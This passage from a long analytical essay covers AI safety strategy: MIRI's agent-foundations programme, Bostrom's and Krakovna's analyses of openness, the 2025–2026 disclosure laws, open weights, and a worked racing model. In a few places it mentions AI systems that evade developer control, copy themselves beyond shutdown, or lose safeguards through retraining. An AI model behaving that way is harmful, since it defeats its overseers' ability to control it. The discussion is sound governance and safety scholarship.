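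He allowed that somebody might succeed without such insight by training a large system whose goals they didn't know, monitoring it heavily, and attempting so little with it that nothing went wrong, but he didn't recommend trying. He also described a rival, the *supervisability principle*. It holds that trainers should focus on comparing the AI's behaviour with human behaviour as accurately as possible, because behaviour is the only thing about the AI that they can compare directly with something already aligned. Both principles favour understanding the AI, but they differ on which facts about it a designer should make clearest.

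Yudkowsky's example only partly supports his principle. Separating beliefs from goals clears up a real confusion. But everyone who trains large networks today can learn about expected utility from a textbook, and they still don't know from this where a network's preferences are stored, if they are stored in any one place. The example also can't show how many comparable ideas remain to be found. Yudkowsky suspected that researchers would have to find them one after another, each depending on the last, and that this was a reason to start early.

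### Knowing before and finding out afterwards

Legibility of design lets builders understand a system before and during construction, while transparency of internals lets people inspect it only afterwards. An engineer who writes a robot's utility function knows what it is before the robot first moves. If the robot's behaviour comes from training instead, an inspector has to search the robot's internals for its goal, and may find that no single part contains it.

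Muehlhauser gave an extreme example in a footnote. If engineers could copy a human brain into a computer today, they could read every bit of the copy, but it would still be mostly a black box. They would come to understand it as neuroscience advanced, and having a copy that is easy to study would help.

A builder who understands a flaw in the plan can change the plan, whereas an inspector may find the flaw after much work already depends on it. Soares once compared early mistakes in AI to a decision made in the early 1970s by the designers of the programming language C, who marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. That choice was still causing security holes decades later. However, early understanding covers only the system as planned. Even if Bird and Layzell had known everything about capacitors, they would still have needed to examine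 the actual board to learn that it was picking up a radio signal.

In practice the two kinds overlap somewhat. Developers inspect partly trained models and change how they train them, and what a team learns from a finished network can help it design the next. But it still matters whether the team understood the system it was building or only the previous one.

### Highly reliable agent design

MIRI's main attempt to gain this understanding in advance was highly reliable agent design, a theoretical programme that sought a complete and principled description of good reasoning and decision-making. One topic was logical uncertainty, which concerns how an agent can soundly assign probabilities to claims it has enough information to settle but not enough time to work out, such as whether an enormous number is prime. Another was how an agent can reason reliably about a more powerful version of itself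 that it can't simulate.

Supporters gave different reasons for thinking that this would make AI safer. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, sorted them into four arguments:

- *Incidental utility*: the research sheds some light on safety, whether or not it is the most important research to do.
- *Deconfusion*: people are too confused about minds and agency to align an AI, just as nobody could have planned a flight to the Moon before calculus, and the theory would clear their heads even if it never became exact.
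- *Precise specification*: the theory would become exact enough for people to build an agent from the ground up.
- *Prediction*: the theory would become exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, however its makers produced it.

Rice and Manheim expressed the difference between precise specification and prediction in logical notation, developing a distinction by MIRI's Abram Demski. Let $P(x)$ now mean that people can understand and predict, to their satisfaction, how an advanced AI system $x$ will act. Precise specification needs a theory under which this holds for at least one system, $\exists x\,P(x)$, and the builders may choose which. Prediction needs it to hold for every system, $\forall x\,P(x)$, including networks that somebody else trained as black boxes. Success at precise specification would give one legible design, while success at prediction would also give inspectors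 the theory they lack. Rice and Manheim found that some critics seemed to attribute the prediction argument to MIRI, but they found nobody at MIRI who made it.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that theories of rationality would ever be exact enough for such a design. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if it still works after people have built two or more levels of further reasoning on top of it, and Shah expected MIRI's theories to fail there. Paul Christiano suspected that good reasoning is simply messy. Others thought machine learning research would clear up confusion too. Wei Dai, who did early work on decision theory, gave it up partly because he feared it might make AI more capable without making it safer.

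In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the most detailed outside assessment. He agreed with much of MIRI's case, including that some mistakes in designing an advanced AI could be catastrophic. He also agreed that people should be very worried if they lack a description of what the system is doing that gives them confidence. But he doubted that highly reliable agent design would provide such a description.

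Dewey put the chance that the research would prove applicable to advanced AI at roughly 25%. The most nearly complete example was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learner with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that it inspired them, but he could find no case where anyone had used a complete description of this sort to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real system. He thought the research would be especially hard to apply if advanced AI arrived soon and resembled existing machine learning. The programme's limited support among AI researchers also worried him. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers, and their reviews suggested that the work had little potential compared with other technical research on the same risks. These two concerns led him to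 lower his estimate to about 20%, assuming that the theory matured and little other safety research took place.

But Dewey thought there was about a 75% chance that some of the other research under way was more promising. He was thinking mainly of an approach he called learning to reason from humans, which drew on Christiano's ideas. Developers would train a system to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval. The system could then reach a terrible decision only through a series of steps that people endorse. It would not need to understand human wishes perfectly, since even a vague understanding is enough to know that people don't want to be killed, and a system with a roughly right idea would ask when unsure. Because of this alternative, Dewey's credence that MIRI's theory would be very helpful fell to around 10%. He put question marks beside the 25% and the 75%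 and said he was probably mistaken somewhere. He still wanted MIRI's work to continue at about its existing size, partly because few others would do it.

Dewey's alternative would give builders a reason to trust a system based on how they made it. This is a weak form of legibility of design, because they still couldn't say what the system's parts do.

Soares thought Dewey had summarised MIRI's case fairly, but wanted to correct the impression that every flaw leads to disaster. He said a careful team's AI would most likely either not work at all or be visibly misaligned, with nobody knowing how to fix it. MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the world has to handle it, and people who understand how such systems do so will be better able to deal with many different failures. He expected methods for directing a machine's thinking at the right problem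 to be especially hard to improvise late in development. He thought AIXI had changed little because it mostly combined ideas the field already used, and he preferred to be judged by examples like Shannon and Bayes.

Another MIRI researcher, speaking personally, argued that better inspection could not make up for the lack of a clear design. Ordinary machine learning, the researcher said, would lead to systems that nobody could interpret and whose goals might drift as the systems improved themselves. Neither transparency tools nor training on deliberately difficult examples would fix this. The only hope was for people to understand much more clearly what they are doing when they build such systems. The interviewer noted that the researcher had argued against the current approach but had given no reason to think MIRI's would work.

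That reply seems right. The claim that trained systems will be completely uninterpretable also looks wrong now, given what people can read with the Jacobian lens. But inspectors still lack the theory of goals that Filan wanted. A theory of agency might supply it, even if nobody ever built an AI from that theory.

### What became of the programme

In 2017 MIRI added a second line of work that aimed more directly at legible designs. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) described a search for new foundations for optimisation, "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go", as an alternative to gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. He expected a general AI built on principles like those of existing systems to be too opaque to align, even after great improvements in robustness. MIRI hired engineers to build software that would test its ideas, and wrote much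 of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Soares warned that the new algorithms would not be classifying pictures of cats any time soon. MIRI kept the technical details private, so outsiders have to rely on MIRI's account of how the work went.

That account came two years later in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), where Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. He wasn't sure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. They had lost hope partly because the work was slow, and they thought general AI might arrive before it could matter.

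The older theoretical research continued, and MIRI highlighted two results from that year. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism concerns reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth, a problem related to that of zero priors.

By January 2024, MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of research and was seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI (MIRI, 2024). That June, it announced that its Agent Foundations team, which had carried on the theoretical work, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had become steadily more pessimistic about such research producing significant results in time. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the team and that he had been out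 of a job for over a month.

Events have not really tested Dewey's low estimate, though it looks good in hindsight. It concerned how much the theory would help if it became mature, and the theory never did. His expectation that advanced AI might well resemble the machine learning of 2017 has held up better. MIRI did not conclude that people can do without understanding the systems they build. The halt it wants would last until humanity's knowledge, and humanity's justified confidence in that knowledge, had changed drastically.

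Some of the people closest to the work still think it was worth doing. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee speaking personally called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen announced that he, Demski, Garrabrant and two others would continue the research at another organisation. He wrote that most engineers can reason precisely about situations they have never seen and base their designs on that reasoning.

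## Which kinds of openness did strategists distinguish?

MIRI's secrecy about its search for legible designs raises the separate question of how much a project should tell outsiders. Bostrom addressed it in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published as a technical report in 2016 and a journal article in 2017. He knew of no earlier academic work on the subject and called his own analysis preliminary.

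### Openness by degrees

Unless he says otherwise, Bostrom uses "openness" to mean that a developer puts all its relevant code into the public domain as soon as it can and publishes its ideas freely. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu came fairly close to this at the time, presenting their latest work at conferences, posting papers online and sometimes releasing the code. A laboratory could always go further, for example by hiring out its staff as consultants to other teams, or by installing cameras and microphones so that outsiders could follow its management meetings.

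Bostrom described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees", meaning a list of scores, one for each kind of information a project could share. A laboratory that publishes every algorithm but hides its plans scores high on openness about science and low on openness about goals. A single overall score would hide this difference, and he thought that different kinds of openness have different consequences.

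Bostrom favoured almost any increase in openness in the near term. Code and ideas cost next to nothing to copy, so releasing them for free lets more people use them. The main economic worry, which goes back to Joseph Schumpeter, is that companies will do less research if rivals can use the results for free. Bostrom thought some incentives would remain. An inventor has a head start while others learn to copy the technique, a company that gives away software can sell support for it, and laboratories attract talented researchers by letting them publish. He was unsure whether requiring every developer to be open would speed up progress or slow it down, but he guessed that a single laboratory choosing to be more open would speed it up.

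### Three routes to the long term

Bostrom asked how openness might affect two problems in the long term. The *control problem* is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The *political problem* is how to get the people and institutions that such AI empowers to use it for the common good. He thought openness might affect these problems by speeding up AI development, making the race to build advanced AI closer, and drawing more people into the work.

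Faster progress matters most to someone who cares chiefly about people now alive. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so if superintelligent AI would greatly reduce deaths, even a small delay would mean many lives lost. Such an AI might also prevent other catastrophes, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics. But faster progress leaves less time to solve the control problem. Bostrom expected safety research to be fairly open in any case, so a general move towards openness would help other AI research more, and safety might fall behind. He gave little weight to the effect of openness on the speed of progress, because he doubted that somewhat more openness would much change when advanced AI arrives.

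A closer race worried him more. If every team has the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more teams will be near the front when someone is about to build superintelligent AI. Suppose the leading team has a working system but needs six more months to design, build and test its controls. It can do this and still finish first if it leads by a year, but if it leads by only two months, a less careful team may overtake it. More rivals also make it more likely that one will go ahead without safeguards. If each had, say, an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 10% with one rival and about 65% with ten.

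Even when the controls are ready, a safe AI might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A team far ahead could accept this for a while and use the time to find controls that slow the AI less, or to reach a worldwide agreement against launching unsafe AI. In a close race, a team that accepted the slowdown could lose its lead.

The six-month case assumes that some of the control work has to wait until the rest of the system is nearly finished. If developers could do all of it beforehand, a short lead would be less dangerous. Both cases also assume that shared ideas keep the rivals close together. If computing power decides the race, publishing code has less effect.

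Bostrom found the political effects of a close race harder to judge. A close race makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, gave this as a reason for spreading AI as widely as possible. Existing governments and large companies could gain or lose influence, depending on what is scarce. If everyone has the algorithms, those with the most computing power have an advantage, and they are mostly already rich or powerful. But if the scarce thing is an idea, openness helps small teams.

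A simple model in one of Bostrom's notes, which he says is too simple to be realistic, shows why. Suppose that an AI requires $k$ separate ideas and that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate $r$ per year. A lone researcher working for $y$ years, with no help from anyone else's publications, finds a given idea with probability $p$. A closed group of $n$ researchers who share everything with one another finds it with probability $q$:

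$$p = 1 - e^{-ry}, \qquad q = 1 - e^{-rny}$$

The group is $(q/p)^k$ times as likely as the individual to find all the ideas. With $ry = 0.1$ and a group of ten, $q/p$ is about 6.6. If the AI needs five ideas, the group is roughly 13,000 times as likely to succeed. But if the first four are already published, the group is only 6.6 times as likely to find the fifth. Openness therefore gives a lone inventor a much better chance of adding the last idea.

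A close race also reduces the chance of a *singleton*, Bostrom's word for a world with a single decision-making body at the top that can solve global coordination problems. He feared that without one, some technology might eventually make attack much easier than defence. For example, if anyone could cheaply engineer a microbe that wrecks the natural environment, and protection remained very expensive, somebody would probably release it.

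Some people hope that many AIs of similar strength would keep one another in check. Bostrom replied that competition among humans did little to help the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them. Openness could also weaken these checks, because laboratories that use the same code may all build AIs with the same flaw.

From the standpoint of reducing existential risk, he judged that a closer race would on balance make both problems worse. He allowed that someone concerned mainly with people alive today might reasonably prefer a closer race, because a small share of an astronomically large fortune is worth far more than nothing, while a large share may be worth only a little more than a small one.

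Wider engagement has more to recommend it. A team soon finds out if its AI can't do something, but it gets less clear feedback about whether the AI is safe, so wishful thinking has more room to distort judgements of safety. Outsiders may correct this. They may also be readier to work on safety, which benefits everyone, than on performance, which mostly benefits the developer. (An exceptionally altruistic team might instead find its focus on safety diluted. Bostrom pointed out that most teams will think they are exceptionally altruistic, so this can easily become an excuse for secrecy.)

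Society can also prepare better if people know what AI can do and what is coming, which requires openness about a project's capabilities and plans but not its code. The same information would help governments see when and where to step in, so Bostrom thought that openness about capabilities might make nationalisation more likely. Openness about science and code might make it less likely, because AI development would then be happening in too many places for one government to take over.

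### The verdicts

Bostrom ended by judging each form of openness separately.

| Form of openness | Bostrom's verdict | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Safety techniques | Good | Outsiders can help to find risks and controls, provided that the project doesn't reveal too much else in the process |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good | Projects with widely attractive aims gain support, and rivals who trust one another have less reason to cut corners |
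| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Society can prepare, but the race may intensify |
| Science and source code | Good in the near term, possibly harmful when advanced AI is close | A leader in a close race can't pause or accept a slower AI |
| Data | Much like science and code | Privacy is an added complication, and many data sets are useful only for one application |

His doubts about sharing science and code concern the final stage of development. If advanced AI is still far off, whatever a laboratory publishes now would probably have spread before advanced AI arrives anyway. Openness therefore does less harm early on, and a project could start open and become closed later.

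But a project that keeps this option gives up one of the main reasons for being open. If a laboratory promises to share whatever it builds, and its rivals believe it, they expect to lose less by coming second and can afford to be careful. If they know that it can stop publishing on the day its AI becomes powerful, the promise is worthless. Bostrom concluded that reversible openness can't serve as a credible commitment to share the benefits of advanced AI. He also noted that closing may be harder than opening, so a project that starts open may lose a choice that a closed one keeps. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma recount in *Unbundling AI Openness* that Musk later sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its early open-source commitments.

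### What a project reveals

All the forms of openness in the table concern what a project could share with outsiders. In his paper, Bostrom does not discuss whether anyone understands the model. A laboratory could be fully open in all these ways and still be unable to explain what its network computes. Even openness about capabilities doesn't require such an explanation, because a developer can measure what a model does and publish the results without knowing how it works.

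Bostrom mostly uses different terms for openness of development and for the ability to inspect AI systems, but note 19 is an exception. It says that in one simple model, "increased transparency about capabilities" would on average intensify the race and make it less likely that anyone solves the control problem, even if it revealed nothing that helps people design AI. "Transparency" here means that competing teams know about one another's progress, which is a form of openness of development. In his chapter with Yudkowsky, "transparent to inspection" describes an algorithm. The words "about capabilities" should keep readers of both texts from concluding that he thought looking inside AI systems was dangerous.

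### Technical and strategic information

In August 2016 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published a short article by Viktoriya Krakovna called *Clopen AI*. It argued against both complete secrecy, which would concentrate the power to create general AI and choose its values in one organisation, and complete openness, which would invite misuse. "Clopen" is a mathematical term for a set that is both open and closed.

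She divided information about AI development into technical information, such as papers, data and code, and strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and the membership of ethics boards. She read Bostrom as saying that openness about strategic information is probably beneficial in both the short and the long term, while openness about technical information is good at first but may later intensify the AI race.

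Dividing openness into technical and strategic kinds is easier to remember than Bostrom's list but less accurate. He approved most firmly of sharing safety techniques, which are technical, and was unsure about sharing forecasts of progress, which are strategic. A laboratory that relied on the two categories alone might make the mistake of withholding its safety methods and announcing its timelines.

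Krakovna added a distinction between papers, data and code. She thought papers and data were more essential to research than code and less dangerous to share. Researchers often can't reproduce a neural network's results from the paper alone, because the results depend on many finely adjusted settings and on the computers used. But anyone with the complete code for a general AI and enough computing power could run it, and it might be impossible to shut down or stop from copying itself across the internet. She still didn't want developers to withhold all their code, because sharing it brings researchers recognition and lets others check their results, and some of it could contribute to safety.

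Her example was the objective function, the part of the code that defines the system's goal. A developer could publish this without the optimiser, which finds ways to achieve that goal. The laboratory with the electricity network, for instance, could publish a formula that penalises a blackout at a hospital ten times as heavily as one at a factory. The public could object to that ratio, and rivals would learn little about how the network prevents blackouts.

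Openness about a system's objective would let people check the aim its builders chose. But in a trained network, the objective describes only what training rewarded, and the network may have learned something else that also scored well, like the image classifier that recognised wolves by the snow in the background. Krakovna thought the objective would be the part of the system that the public could most easily understand. That seems right, but the public also needs some assurance that the system follows it.

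She doubted that anyone could easily verify how much technical information a company was sharing, or enforce either openness or secrecy. So she proposed that the leading companies agree on guidelines for what to share in the short and long term.

### What today's laws require

Legislators have since made some disclosure compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill aimed at preventing catastrophic harm from the largest models. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as much narrower and very light-touch, relying on transparency to bring about safety and accountability.

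AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text of the act. The act covers models trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and puts most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework describing how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards they apply, how they use outside assessors and how they ensure that they follow their own procedures. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident, for example by evading its developer's control.

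Developers send other information only to the state. Large developers must give California's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days. These reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, but from 2027 the office must produce an anonymised annual summary of incidents.

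Bostrom had foreseen something like this. He noted that some people would prefer to direct disclosures to chosen audiences, fearing that a wide public debate would generate "more heat than light", while others would insist that society as a whole should discuss such important matters. He didn't mention that the confidential channel lets a government learn what a company's unreleased models might do without the company's rivals learning it too, which should avoid much of the danger he saw in openness about capabilities. But the public can't easily tell whether the government has responded sensibly.

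New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its framework requirements copy California's, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). But the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, rather than California's 15 days. It also requires large developers to file a statement with the state identifying their main owners, which at a private company means anyone with a stake of 5% or more.

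The European Union's AI Act divides information more finely by audience. As of July 2026, the European Commission's *Article 53* lists the duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Providers must keep technical documentation, including their testing process and its results, and supply it to the authorities on request. They must give companies that build products on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. For the public, they must publish a summary of the content used in training. The documentation for the authorities must include the model's architecture and number of parameters, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. This requirement is the closest any of the three laws comes to openness about science, but the authorities must keep trade secrets confidential.

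The EU puts further duties on providers of models that it classes as posing a systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they must notify the Commission when they are developing such a model. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) also lists adversarial testing, risk mitigation, reporting serious incidents and adequate cybersecurity.

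| Bostrom's form | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Safety techniques | Public outline of safeguards and of how the developer assesses them | Testing process and results, for the authorities on request |
| Capabilities | Public summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for released models; confidential ones for models in internal use | Information for the authorities on request and for companies building on the model |
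| Goals and governance | Public account of a model's intended uses and of internal procedures; in New York, main owners named to the state | A model's intended tasks, for the authorities on request |
| Data | Not required by these two acts | Public summary of training content |
| Science and source code | Not required | Some technical detail, for the authorities on request |

A separate California law requires developers to post documentation about the data they used to train generative AI systems, according to CalMatters.

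Legislators have mostly required the forms of openness that Bostrom thought good or mixed, and have left alone the code and science that he thought might be harmful later. Schumpeter's worry therefore hardly applies, since a company can describe its safeguards without giving away the ideas that earn it money. The largest gap is openness about goals, because none of these duties makes a company say what it intends to do with very powerful AI or how it would share the gains. Yet Bostrom thought that rivals who expected to gain from one another's success would be under less pressure to sacrifice safety.

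The laws only partly solve Krakovna's problem of verification. California and New York forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Developers may redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation, including a failure to follow its own framework, and up to $3 million for a later one. The maximum first fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in more than $500 million a year. The state will also depend heavily on the company's own summaries to learn of problems.

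### Open weights and graded release

Bostrom's list does not include a form of openness that has since become central, the release of *open weights*, in which a developer lets anyone download a model's trained parameters. A rival with only the code and data still needs a great deal of computing power to train a model, while a rival with the weights already has the trained model. By the logic of Bostrom's argument about the race, open weights should therefore bring competitors closer together than open code does, because they provide the product of the computing power and data that would otherwise keep teams apart. This applies only to the released model, and anyone who wants a better one has to do more training.

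*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that open-weight models lagged 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. With a 5-month lag, freely available models would match the leader's present abilities before it finished six months of work on its controls. This is only loosely comparable to Bostrom's case, since matching a leader's current model isn't the same as overtaking the leader, and the leader's closest rivals may well be other closed laboratories.

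The AI Act treats open weights partly as a substitute for documentation. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes the weights along with information about architecture and use, need not prepare documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. It must still summarise the training content. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so providers that openly release the most powerful models must also prepare the documentation.

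The case for restricting weights rests more on misuse than on the race between developers. Misuse was also Krakovna's reason for not publishing the full code of a general AI. Özcan and colleagues stress that a developer can't recall weights once people have copied them. Users can cheaply retrain a model to remove its safeguards, and even well-meaning users can weaken them by accident. Licence terms offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet Chinese users allegedly used its models for military purposes.

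They propose making release depend on evidence of safety. Most models could remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but offered clear scientific benefits, the developer could restrict downloads to researchers whose credentials it had checked, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. Other researchers could use a sandbox, an isolated environment where they experiment with a model without holding its weights.

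Other proposals divide openness further. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, who cite Bostrom, replace the line between open and closed with a matrix in which data, trained models, source code, documentation, metadata and infrastructure each have their own degree of openness. They also refer to Irene Solaiman's scale, which runs from fully closed systems, through staged release and various forms of online access, to downloadable and fully open ones. *Calibrating Openness in AI* (2025) adds what others may do with the published material and who organises its development. If two companies published the same kinds of files but only one permitted commercial use, a classification based only on the files would miss the difference.

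These proposals mostly concern what Bostrom grouped under science, code and data, the kinds of openness he doubted most. Özcan and colleagues connect them with the forms of openness that the laws cover, because they would let a developer release weights only after showing what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. They criticise Meta for releasing its most advanced models without publishing an assessment of them against its own safety framework.

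Graded release also changes how a project decides when to stop being open. Bostrom imagined a project that closes as the critical time approaches, which requires somebody to recognise that time. Under graded release, the developer decides model by model, according to what each one can do. This requires no forecast, but it does require a reliable test that every developer uses. In 2025 Anthropic said its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but did not disclose its exact tests and thresholds. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of an updated R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous. But if it was, Anthropic's caution would have protected the public only a little. Özcan and colleagues therefore want government AI safety institutes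 to develop shared thresholds and tests.

They also recognise that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release. Most of the world would then have no access to the most powerful AI, but they think this might still be the safest course. Those with access would hold the kind of advantage that Musk wanted openness to prevent.

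## Is a race safer when rivals can see each other's progress?

Bostrom had doubts about revealing capabilities because doing so could make a race fiercer, a risk he had already studied mathematically. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. They concluded that the danger grows as the teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities, and called this an information hazard, a harm that comes from spreading true information. Working through the model by hand shows that this conclusion holds only under certain conditions.

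### The race as a game

Suppose $n$ teams are racing. Each has a capability $c$, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and $\mu$. Each then chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

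A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. If $e$ is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If $e$ is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so $\mu$ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If $\mu$ is 0.1, even the weakest team can beat a fully careful rival by cutting its safety to just under 0.9. If $\mu$ is 10, most gaps in skill are too wide to close by cutting safety.

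Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing only its own. They did this for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

### What each state of knowledge does to safety

It may seem strange for a team not to know its own capability. But Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was. Teams in this position all face the same decision and choose the same $s$. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. A win is worth $es$ more to it than a loss, because it gets $s$ rather than $(1-e)s$. But it would have won one time in $n$ anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk $\varepsilon$ of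 disaster. At equilibrium the gain $\varepsilon es/\mu$ equals the loss $\varepsilon/n$, so

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}, \qquad \text{risk of disaster} = 1 - \frac{\mu}{en} \qquad (\mu < en).$$

If $\mu$ is $en$ or more, every team chooses total safety and the risk is zero.

Now let each team know its own capability but nobody else's. With two teams, try the rule that safety is a fixed fraction $k$ of capability, $s = kc$. The stronger team then always has the higher score. A team that lowers its safety by $\varepsilon$ can overtake a rival who is up to $\varepsilon/(1-k)$ more capable, so its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/((1-k)\mu)$, and each extra win is worth $ekc$. It would have won anyway with probability $c/\mu$, so the extra disasters cost it $\varepsilon c/\mu$. The two balance when $ek = 1-k$, which makes $k$ equal to $1/(1+e)$. The general result for $n$ teams is

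$$s(c) = \frac{c}{en-e+1}, \qquad \text{risk} = 1 - \frac{n\mu}{(n+1)(en-e+1)} \qquad (\mu < en-e+1).$$

The risk follows from the safety rule because the strongest of $n$ teams has capability $n\mu/(n+1)$ on average. For larger $\mu$, some teams are strong enough to choose total safety, and the risk is $(en-e+1)^n / ((n+1)\mu^n)$.

Finally, let everyone know everyone's capability. Then only the gap $\Delta$ between the top two teams matters. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a level just below $s - \Delta$, which is then also roughly what winning is worth to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. The leader therefore keeps its place only if $(1-e)s$ is at least $s - \Delta$, so its safety can't exceed $\Delta/e$. The gap averages $\mu/(n+1)$, and

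$$\text{risk} = 1 - \frac{\mu}{e(n+1)} \qquad (\mu < e).$$

For larger $\mu$, where the leader sometimes reaches total safety, the formula gains the term $(\mu-e)^{n+1}/(e(n+1)\mu^n)$. If two laboratories have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.2. If the runner-up's capability were 0.1, the leader could choose total safety.

Three cases with two teams show how these formulas compare:

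| Enmity $e$ | $\mu$ | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

When $e$ and $\mu$ are both 1, teams with no information about capabilities choose a safety level of 0.5. Teams that know only their own capability choose a safety level of half that capability, so only a team with the maximum capability reaches 0.5. The winner's capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3. The winner's safety also averages 1/3 when all capabilities are public, because it then equals the gap between the teams' capabilities, which averages 1/3.

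Doubling $\mu$ makes teams with no information perfectly safe. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams still cut corners, since a disaster is little worse for them than the loss they already expect, but they rarely win. When capabilities are public, strong teams also cut corners if the runner-up is close, so the risk is higher. The relative difference grows with $\mu$. Under private knowledge, the winner is dangerous only if all $n$ teams are weak, and the chance of that shrinks like $1/\mu^n$. Under public knowledge, the top two teams only need to be close, and the chance of that shrinks like $1/\mu$.

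When $e$ and $\mu$ are both 0.5, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Under private knowledge, the winner has an average capability of 1/3 and sets its safety at two-thirds of that, or 0.22. Under public knowledge, the average gap is 1/6 and the leader sets its safety at twice the gap, or 0.33. Public knowledge is also safer for any number of teams when $\mu$ is below $e$ and $e$ is below 1. With two teams and $e$ at 0.5, private knowledge becomes safer once $\mu$ passes about 1.67. At $\mu = 2$, the risk is 0.19 with private knowledge and 0.23 with public knowledge.

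The report's abstract overstates the results by presenting the danger as rising the more teams know about one another. Complete ignorance is always safest in the model, but nobody can restore it once teams know how good they are. Armstrong and colleagues note an exception in the body of the report, where they suggest encouraging teams to share more if capability counts for little and enmity is low, and locking up private knowledge otherwise. The abstract of the journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), makes any practical lesson depend on whether the results persist in more realistic models.

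Adding teams also has a mixed effect. It always raises the risk when teams know nothing or everything. Under private knowledge with $e$ at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0.78 to 0.86 if $\mu$ is 0.5, but lowers it from 0.03 to about 0.01 if $\mu$ is 5. The risk falls in the second case because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

### When the better team can lose

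Researchers connected with GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, developed a more realistic model. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) objected to two assumptions of the 2013 model: that the team with the highest score is certain to win, however small its lead, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. The peer-reviewed version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), presents the model as a race between two states.

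They keep the same capabilities, safety levels and enmity, but make winning a matter of chance. If $k = c - s$ is a state's score, the probability that state $i$ beats state $j$ is

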